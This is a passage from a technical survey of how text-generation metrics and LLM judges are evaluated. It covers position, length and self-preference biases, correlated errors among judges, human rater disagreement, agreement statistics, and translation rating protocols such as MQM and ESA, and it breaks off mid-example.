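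Some judges are much less sensitive than others to the order in which they see two answers. In an experiment on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs and chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on only 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second position. Evaluators therefore have to test the specific combination of judge and prompt they use.

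The usual correction for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but it also discards any evidence from the judge about which text in those pairs was better. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the correction turned more than half of the comparisons into ties.

Letting the judge itself declare ties is not a reliable alternative. In Zarei and colleagues' basic protocol, adding an "equal" option made the two verdicts disagree more often in six of eight settings, because many pairs received a winner in one order and a tie in the other. The best results came from having the judge write an analysis first, assess four criteria separately and declare ties where needed. This reduced disagreement by 44–65% compared with assessing the criteria separately without the analysis or the tie option.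 But the same summary won in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. Zarei and colleagues did not test whether the remaining verdicts matched human preferences.

Order can also affect ratings of a single text. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a language model's scores can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible marks or the criteria.

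### Length

Longer answers can contain more facts, and people often prefer them. A judge model trained on human text and preferences can learn to treat length as a sign of quality and score longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing.

In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about 10% of the length of its article. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, with winners about one word longer on average. The drop from 74% to 57% can't all be attributed to length bias, because some of the longer drafts may have been more informative and the rewriting may have changed their content.

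Judges' preference for longer answers is not always large. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked answers from five models to 3,000 questions, and the longer answer ranked higher in only 53.7% of the 149,290 pairwise comparisons implied by those rankings.

Evaluators often cannot rewrite the outputs, so they adjust the scores instead. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a system's answers to a fixed set of instructions with those of a baseline model. The system's score is its win rate. In 2024 the developers added a length-controlled version, which fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form:

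P(judge prefers the system) = σ(a + b × d + c)

Here a reflects how good the system is relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, c allows for the difficulty of the instruction, and σ converts the sum into a probability. After estimating the coefficients, the program sets d to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. This average estimates how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

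For example, suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.6, c is zero and the system's answers are all one unit longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate is σ(0.8), or 69%. Setting d to zero lowers it to σ(0.2), or 55%.

The regression removes the part of the preference that varies with length, whatever its cause. It cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so a system whose longer answers really are more complete may lose credit it deserves. Biases unrelated to length remain, and they can easily be large enough to change the ranking. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of only 1.09 percentage points between neighbouring systems in the top ten of one snapshot of the length-controlled leaderboard.

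### A judge's own or familiar text

A language model judge that rates its own answers higher than others may be right, if its answers are better. To measure self-preference, researchers therefore have to control for the quality of the answers.

Awuni and colleagues did this by keeping the answering model fixed and changing the judge. Models from four families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments. Each judge was smaller or larger than the answering model from its family, so no judge saw its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

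| Family that wrote the answer | With a judge from the same family | Average with the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each model family's answers did better with its own judge than with other families' judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler method compares how one judge rates its own family's answers and those of other families. By that method, Qwen's judge appears strongly biased (16 points) and Yi's unbiased (−0.4), mostly because Qwen's answers did well with every judge and Yi's did badly. When the same family's answers are compared across judges, the advantage is 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

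Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Judges gave text from their own model family about twice the per-token probability they gave other text. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure of familiarity to a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style, the coefficient for shared family fell by 61%. This correlation does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

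The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that got a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, and may vote for its own by guesswork. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much the vote changed. With this control, about half of the earlier findings they reproduced were no longer statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B's apparent self-preference on a reading test fell from 33.5% to slightly below zero, but Qwen2.5 32B's on AlpacaEval questions fell only from 22.3% to 11.9%.

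*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind ratings after similar controls. But the judges rated items they had selected rather than written, so the items lacked the stylistic cues of the judges' own writing. Scores shifted when labels attributed identical items to the judge or to another model. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, and none met their criterion for favouring its own model family.

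The bias can persist even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Some of that gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When the code was grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 too high relative to a panel of judges, after allowing for its general leniency. Unlike Awuni and colleagues, Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity explained little of the bias, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

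Hiding the names of the models seems to do little to reduce bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also used medical answers, found that revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%. Excluding judges from the same provider as the system under test is a better correction.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much it can matter when a model judges its own answers. The study cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models noticed that information was missing. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated its own answers overconfident in 14% of cases, the second-best result. Judges from the three other providers put the figure at 30%, which ranked GPT-5.5 third. GPT-5.5 also judged the other models leniently. After allowing for that, its bias toward its own answers was about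 10 percentage points, but 50 conversations are too few to establish that the bias is real. Excluding models from judging their own answers creates another problem, because each model then faces a different set of judges, some stricter than others.

### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Classification accuracy compares each prediction with a label, using a rule that is not learned from data. The rule therefore cannot share a misconception with the classifier, and evaluators can correct faulty labels like those in ImageNet. A trained metric or an LLM judge may have the same gaps as the system it scores. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the system may repeat it and the judge may accept it. MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3, so it could have this problem with any translation system built on the same model.

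Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from law. GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students. Yet each LLM judge's correlation with the students' average rating was only between 0.16 and 0.33.

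Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern the models share rather than human judgement. The students' low alpha is hard to interpret, however. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5, and alpha can be low when ratings vary so little. Such ratings also limit the correlation any judge could achieve. If 0.09 is taken as the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. The judges also agreed with each other no better than the students did on whether the analyses were concise, with alphas of 0.08 and 0.11.

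Studies with known answers measure shared errors more directly. Suppose two judges choose between two responses and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong less than 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases, and their agreement reduces the risk of error only from 8% to about 5%.

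The correlation of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with trusted labels. The three judges were 91–93% accurate, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

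n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, the three judges were worth about 1.4. The table compares them with larger panels from three studies.

| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better response | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 10 judges from 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better response | 0.21 | 3.5 |
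| 9 judges from 7 families (Kohli) | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | Labelling products for online shops | 0.36 | 2.6 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that all nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth about two independent votes on a second test, which involved choosing the better response.

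A panel with a low independent equivalent can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the panel was more accurate than any single judge, whereas in Kohli's tests the best judge did as well as the panel or better. More independence doesn't guarantee better decisions, either. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding weaker open models to six frontier judges raised the independent equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different providers reached 93.3% on their own.

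Experts may reject an open-ended response even when every judge approves it. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges approved 31 of the 50 medical responses that two independent clinicians also rated. The stricter clinician accepted 74% of those 31, and the more lenient one accepted 84%. The sample is small, and the clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 responses.

DeShong and colleagues therefore use agreement among judges only to choose which judges to check against experts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and the errors it shares with other judges. For open-ended text, those labels usually have to come from people.

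## Human ratings as the standard of comparison

Metric developers treat people's ratings as the standard, but people who rate the same text often give it very different scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, describes a test in which ten professional annotators who had specialised in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. If a translation's scores had that standard deviation, averaged 70 and followed a bell curve, about a third of them would fall below 54 or above 86.

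Some of this spread is harmless, because an annotator who is strict with everything lowers all their scores alike and leaves the order of the translations unchanged. But the annotators also disagreed about the order. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them into a gold score for each translation. Given two translations of the same text, an annotator preferred the one with the higher gold score in only 54.7% of cases on average.

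Tencent's team compares the 15.6 points with 3.3 points across ten runs of its LLM judge, and concludes that the judge is far more consistent than people. But the two figures measure different things. Ten runs of one judge show how consistent it is with itself, and the human equivalent would be one annotator scoring the same translation ten times.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from slips, as when a tired rater overlooks a missing "not" and gives full marks to a translation that reverses the meaning. Unclear instructions cause disagreement even among careful raters. Two raters told to mark "quality" may apply different rules if the instructions don't specify whether a factual error matters more than clumsy wording. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to work out what their author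 meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

Raters can also disagree when they have made no mistakes and understood the instructions. One rater may consider an answer about a drug's side effects helpful if it gives the three most common effects, while another may want the full list. More ratings would average out mistakes and better instructions would prevent misunderstandings, but neither would settle which of these two raters is right.

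*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. Professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, and some translations appeared twice. Two scores from the same translator for the same text differed by 5.9 points on average, while scores from two different translators differed by 15.9. If the differences follow a bell curve, a translator's own inconsistency accounts for about (5.9/15.9)², or 14%, of the variance in the disagreement between translators. The real share may be larger, because translators may have remembered their first score.

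The researchers also tested clearer guidelines, with a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means. A score between 65 and 80, for example, means the translation needs only light proofreading. With these changes, the average gap between translators fell to 13.4 points, while the gap between one translator's two scores was almost unchanged, at 5.5. Unclear instructions had apparently caused some of the disagreement, but most of it remained.

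### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label 100 answers as good or bad:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: bad | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 answers. But each calls 80% of the answers good, so they would often agree even if they handed out verdicts at random. They would both say "good" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "bad" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement p_o exceeds this chance agreement p_e, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

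κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The low value of 0.375 for the table reflects disagreement about which answers are bad. Rater A calls 20 answers bad, and rater B calls half of those good, so a team looking for bad answers would get very different lists from the two raters.

If each rater had called half of the answers good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A kappa from an easy test set, where nearly every answer is good, is therefore hard to compare with one from a more varied set. Krippendorff's alpha also depends on how often raters give each score, as the law students' ratings of GPT-5.4's analyses showed. Alpha can handle more than two raters and can count a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and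 5. Neither statistic can distinguish a rater's mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion.

### How unreliable ratings limit a metric's correlation

Unreliable ratings also lower the ceiling on a metric's correlation with people. To see by how much, let H be a panel's average rating of an output. It is the sum of T, the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, and E, the error that comes from having asked only a few. If a metric's scores M are unrelated to E, then

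corr(M, H) = corr(M, T) × √(var(T) / var(H)) = corr(M, T) × √R

where R is the reliability of the panel's average. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so corr(M, H) cannot exceed √R. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80.

Researchers can use the same formula to correct an observed correlation. If a metric correlates at 0.72 with this panel, its estimated correlation with T is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. The correction assumes that the metric and the panel do not share errors. A metric trained on ratings from the same few people could learn their quirks, in which case the formula would no longer apply.

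More raters raise the ceiling. If one rater has reliability R_1, the average of k such raters has the reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_k = k × R_1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R_1)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.37, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.64 and the average of ten has 0.85, so the ceiling rises from 0.61 to 0.80 with three raters and 0.92 with ten. (The number of ratings needed for a release decision also depends on the number of test items.) However, extra raters only bring H closer to T, which is the opinion of a particular kind of rater following particular instructions. T can change if either the kind of rater or the instructions change.

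### Rating protocols in translation

Translation researchers mainly use three rating protocols, which Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, describe along with their software for running human evaluations.

| Protocol | What the rater does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (DA) | Gives the translation one number | 0–100 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks every error, with its category and severity | Weighted sum of errors |
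| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks every error with its severity, then gives one number | 0–100 |

In a newer variant of ESA, raters start from an automatic metric's error marks and correct them. This is more efficient, but the resulting ratings are a questionable standard for testing metrics because a metric has influenced them.

The usual MQM weights are 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 as the best balance between ranking systems stably and being able to tell them apart. With that weight, a translation with one major error scores worse than one with four minor errors, but with a weight of 3 it would score better. A minor punctuation error counts 0.1, and a segment too garbled to annotate counts 25.

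Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators apply MQM to entries from WMT 2020, with the whole document in view. WMT's own ratings of the Chinese-to-English entries came from crowdworkers, who gave scores from 0 to 100. The researchers also had crowdworkers and a second group of professionals rate the translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6, to separate the effects of the raters and the protocol. The table shows where five of the ten Chinese-to-English entries ranked.

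| | WMT crowd, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translation B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The two groups of professionals shared no members and used different protocols, yet they ranked all ten entries in the same order, apart from one tie. The two crowd rankings differed from the professionals' and from each other. In this comparison, the ranking depended more on who did the rating than on whether they marked individual errors.

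The crowd had disadvantages besides lack of expertise. The professionals gave three ratings per segment, while the crowdworkers on the 0–6 scale gave one. WMT's crowdworkers compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source, so they may have penalised good translations that differed from the reference. The crowd's averages on the 0–6 scale ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, so small fluctuations could change the order.

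The ranking even depended on how the ratings were processed. WMT normally adjusts each rater's scores for how strict that rater is and how widely their scores vary. This adjustment moved VolcTrans from fifth to first and DeepMind's entry from first to sixth.

Freitag and colleagues found that most metrics agreed with the MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did, and that metrics based on learned representations of text could outperform crowdworkers. A developer who tested such a metric against the crowd scores might have rejected it for disagreeing with them, even though it was closer to the professionals' ratings.

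### Context and comparison

In 2018, researchers claimed that a Chinese-to-English translation system had reached human parity, because raters gave its output and a professional translation similar scores. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questions the choice of raters and the lack of context in that comparison. For example, a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that a translation gives the same company two names in consecutive sentences. In a 2021 study, professionals who could read whole documents ranked every human translation above every machine translation, in both Chinese to English and English to German.

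Machine translation has since improved. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, professional translators gave higher average scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's Japanese translations than to a human professional's. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four side by side. Chance may explain the change, because the gaps were small. In the one-at-a-time display, the human translation scored 75.5, only a point below the entry in third place. When raters saw three translations together, their average disagreement also fell from 20 points to 17, and they spent less time on each translation.

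A comparison text can especially help less expert raters. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and English teachers rate stories written by people and by a language model. The teachers' ratings distinguished the two groups of stories, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not, even though the researchers had applied strict qualification filters. The crowdworkers' judgements improved when they saw a model's story alongside a human one, apparently because they could calibrate against the human story.

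Readers of older studies often cannot tell which of these conditions applied. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on open-ended generation and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their crowdsourcing tasks. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. If so, crowdworkers may favour fluent text even when it contains factual errors, and a metric that agrees with them may do the same.

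### SummEval and its two panels

Expert and crowd ratings can diverge even when both panels are reliable. SummEval, a widely used dataset for testing summarisation metrics, contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Unusually, the dataset keeps the two panels' ratings separate.

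In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used Qwen2.5 32B to give every summary a probability-weighted rating and compared these ratings with each panel's average.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
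| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge scores agree moderately with the expert panel's ratings and almost not at all with the crowd panel's. Random error in the crowd ratings cannot explain this difference. The crowd panel's average has a reliability of about 0.83, which allows a correlation of up to 0.91. For coherence, correcting for unreliability raises the judge's correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033. The expert panel's reliability ranges from 0.71 for relevance to 0.96 for consistency, so both panels would pass a check of reliability alone.

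The judge does not seem to be the problem either, since the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than it did. Narayanan also ran smaller versions of the judge. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.55 for the largest, with 32 billion. Correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

To find out what the crowdworkers were responding to, Narayanan measured how much of the variance in each panel's ratings depended on which system had written the summary. The share was 18–34% for the experts, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance alone would produce. The article explained 11–16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, against about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers' agreement with each other therefore had little to do with differences between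 the systems, so their ratings, however reliable, are useless for testing whether a metric can rank these systems.

Narayanan tested two other explanations for the disagreement between crowdworkers and experts. SummEval had noted that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar marks on all four criteria, as if rating a general impression. But the crowd's and experts' overall averages correlated at only 0.07, so a general impression does not explain the disagreement. Summary length also explained little, with correlations below 0.09.

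The cause remains unknown, partly because the panels differed in more than expertise. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, while the experts rated twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, so some of their final agreement may reflect persuasion or conformity, which would overstate their reliability. Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did poor work. They were native English speakers who had passed a screening and earned an average of $12 an hour.

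A mix-up in the data could also produce this pattern, though there is no direct evidence that one occurred. If each article's crowd ratings had been matched to the wrong systems' summaries, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their ratings would still vary by article, but differences between systems would vanish and the correlation with the experts' ratings would be close to zero. Narayanan's checks, which covered the number of ratings and the agreement within each panel, would not detect such an error.

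The experiment also used only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt per criterion. Narayanan examined 13 datasets for testing judges and found that only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual outputs. Most of the others lacked two identifiable panels who rated the same items, or had merged the ratings. Other datasets could therefore have a similar split that nobody can detect.

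### When more than one rating is reasonable

A single rater may consider two answers to the same question defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most evaluations use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

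Forced choice can lead a team to pick the wrong judge. Suppose human raters consider 60 of 100 comments clearly acceptable, 20 clearly toxic and 20 borderline, meaning that either label would be reasonable. When forced to choose, the raters label the borderline comments acceptable. Judge A also rates both labels as reasonable for those 20 comments, but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B rates only "acceptable" as reasonable for them.

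| | Agreement on forced choices | Agreement on response sets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 100% |
| Judge B | 100% | 80% |

A team that relied on forced choices would pick judge B. If the team wanted to filter out every comment that people could reasonably consider toxic, judge B would let all 20 borderline comments through. Judge A's interpretation of the comments matches the raters', and it differs only in how it breaks ties.

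Guerdan and colleagues compared the usual forced-choice method with response sets on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as judges. In the worst case, the judge that looked best under forced choice performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets.

Response sets are rare in existing datasets, so the size of the loss is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reconstructed the human response sets from forced choices. It assumed that a certain fraction of the people who chose the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and tried different values for that fraction. It also proposed estimating the fraction more cheaply by collecting both types of rating for a sample of about 200 items and using the relationship between them to convert the rest.

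### Disagreement as information

If disagreement can be reasonable, averaging the ratings loses information. As Narayanan notes, Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that variation among annotators is a signal and not just noise. Suppose 60% of readers find a chatbot's reply helpful and 40% find it patronising. A majority vote records the reply as helpful, just as it would if everyone had found it helpful. A developer would learn more from a metric that predicted the 60–40 split than from one that predicted only the majority verdict, because the split shows which replies a large minority dislikes.

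This approach also has difficulties. The observed split includes rating mistakes, so a developer would need repeated ratings from the same people to estimate how much of the disagreement is real. Someone also has to decide whose opinions to include. In the earlier version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues list eight ratings per summary for SummEval, which matches its three experts and five crowdworkers combined. If they did pool the two panels, the resulting distribution depends heavily on the arbitrary ratio of crowdworkers to experts. And to choose between two systems, a team must still decide how much weight to give a dissatisfied minority.

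Classification has the same problem. Guerdan and colleagues' 11 tasks include labelling comments as toxic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, both of which researchers routinely score by accuracy. Some people would say that "A musician is performing" follows from "A man is holding a guitar on a stage", while others would object that the man might be a technician. If 55 of 100 people say that it follows, researchers who score by accuracy treat that label as being as certain as one on which all 100 agree.

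Changing the standard takes more work for a text metric than for classification accuracy. After relabeling a classification test set, a team only has to compare the predictions with the new labels. For a text metric, the team has to collect new ratings of the systems' outputs and repeat the meta-evaluation. If the metric was trained on the old ratings, the team may also have to retrain it.

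## Measuring agreement between a metric and human raters

Two evaluators who accept the same panel's ratings can still disagree about which metric matches them best, because a metric can do well by one measure of agreement and badly by another. Some statistics take into account the size of the differences between scores, while others use only the order of the scores. Some compare only translations of the same text, while others pool all the texts.

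### Pearson correlation and outlying systems

For years, WMT ranked metrics by Pearson's correlation coefficient. If n systems have human scores h_i and metric scores m_i, with averages h̄ and m̄, the coefficient is

r = Σ (h_i − h̄)(m_i − m̄) / √(Σ (h_i − h̄)² × Σ (m_i − m̄)²)

Pearson correlation is 1 if the metric's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores, −1 if they fall in a straight line, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. It depends on how well the metric reproduces the relative sizes of the gaps between systems, as well as their order. Because the formula multiplies distances from the average, a system far from the others has a large influence on the result.

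Suppose people give four good translation systems average scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 43, 42, 41 and 40. The metric ranks them in reverse order, and the Pearson correlation is −1. Now add one bad system with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 10. The correlation rises to +0.99, because the bad system contributes 80% of the sum in the numerator of the correlation formula. A team using this metric to choose among the four good systems would still get every comparison wrong.

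*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes a similar pattern in WMT's 2019 results. When the organisers included many systems, leading metrics reached correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9. The correlations were much lower among the few best systems, and some were negative among the best four.

Even without outliers, correlations are lower among similar systems. Suppose the metric's error in a system's average score has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation between the metric and true quality is 3/√(3² + 1²), or about 0.95. Among the top systems, where quality might vary by only 0.5 points, the correlation is 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²), or about 0.45, even though the metric is just as accurate. With only four systems, chance also has a large effect, since a metric that ordered them at random would get a negative correlation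 about half the time. A correlation therefore depends on the set of systems as well as the metric, and one measured on a varied set is little help in choosing between two strong systems.

### Comparing systems in pairs

Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy limit the influence of outliers by using only the order of the scores. If the metric and the panel order C pairs of systems the same way and D pairs the opposite way, with no ties, then

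τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

In the example, the metric ranks all six pairs of the four good systems incorrectly, so τ is −1 and pairwise accuracy is 0. The bad system adds four easy pairs, which the metric ranks correctly. They raise τ to −0.2 and accuracy to 40%, but both are still below what random guessing would give on average.

The drawback is that every pair of systems counts equally, however close their scores are. If the panel's averages for two systems are 81.0 and 81.1, the order may be due to chance in which raters saw which translations, yet a metric that reverses it is penalized as much as one that ranks a terrible system above an excellent one.

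Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes into account how certain each ordering is. For systems A and B, a program randomly swaps their scores on individual segments, recalculates A's lead over B, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which A's lead is at least as large as it really was. It is close to 0 if A is clearly better, close to 1 if A is clearly worse, and around 0.5 if the two are hard to separate. The program computes one p-value from the human scores (p_H) and one from the metric's scores (p_M). Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, give the formula:

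soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − average of |p_H − p_M| over all pairs

The table shows how the two kinds of accuracy treat four invented pairs.

| | p_H | p_M | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clearly favour A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Both nearly tied, in opposite orders | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| People nearly tied, metric clearly favours A | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
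| People clearly favour A, metric clearly favours B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

The low credit for the third pair is debatable. It is appropriate if the metric is overconfident. But a metric precise enough to detect a real difference gets the same low credit if the panel rated too few translations to detect it.

In practice, switching from ordinary to soft pairwise accuracy seems to make little difference to which metrics do well. Lavie and colleagues calculated both for the 2025 WMT evaluation and found very similar scores and rankings. The soft version did separate the metrics into 20 groups with statistically significant differences between them, compared with 10 for the ordinary version. But it has a technical flaw, because it averages a metric's scores over segments, and BLEU and chrF don't calculate a system's score that way.

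### Ties between single translations

Two systems rarely have exactly the same average over a test set, but human raters often give two translations of a paragraph the same score, especially if both are good. A metric that gives scores to many decimal places almost never produces a tie. If only correctly ordered pairs counted as successes, the metric would fail on every pair that raters had tied.

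*Ties Matter* (2023), by the developers of a statistic that WMT later adopted, treats each comparison as a choice between three answers: the first translation is better, the second is better, or they are tied. The statistic is

accuracy = (pairs in the correct order + correctly predicted ties) / all pairs

Tie calibration makes this workable for metrics with continuous scores. It counts two translations as tied if the metric's scores differ by no more than a threshold ε, and chooses the ε that gives the metric its highest accuracy. Suppose people score three translations of a paragraph 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.81, 0.80 and 0.55. The metric gets two of the three pairs right without calibration and all three with ε = 0.02.

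Tie-calibrated accuracy can look respectable even when a metric detects almost no differences in quality. In the English-to-German part of the 2024 WMT evaluation, a metric that predicted a tie for every pair had an accuracy of 0.429, because human raters had tied 42.9% of the pairs. BLEU's accuracy was 0.431, and the best of the 26 metrics reached 0.542, about 11 percentage points above the metric that always predicted a tie.

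### Pooling inputs and the sentinel metrics

Evaluators who measure agreement on single translations must also decide which translations to compare with each other. The simplest method is to pool all the scores and calculate one correlation. A metric can then correlate well with human ratings by giving lower scores to translations of difficult source texts, even if it doesn't score good translations of the same text above bad ones.

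For example, three systems translate an easy text and a hard one:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text, human score | 92 | 90 | 88 |
| Easy text, metric score | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Hard text, human score | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| Hard text, metric score | 50 | 52 | 54 |

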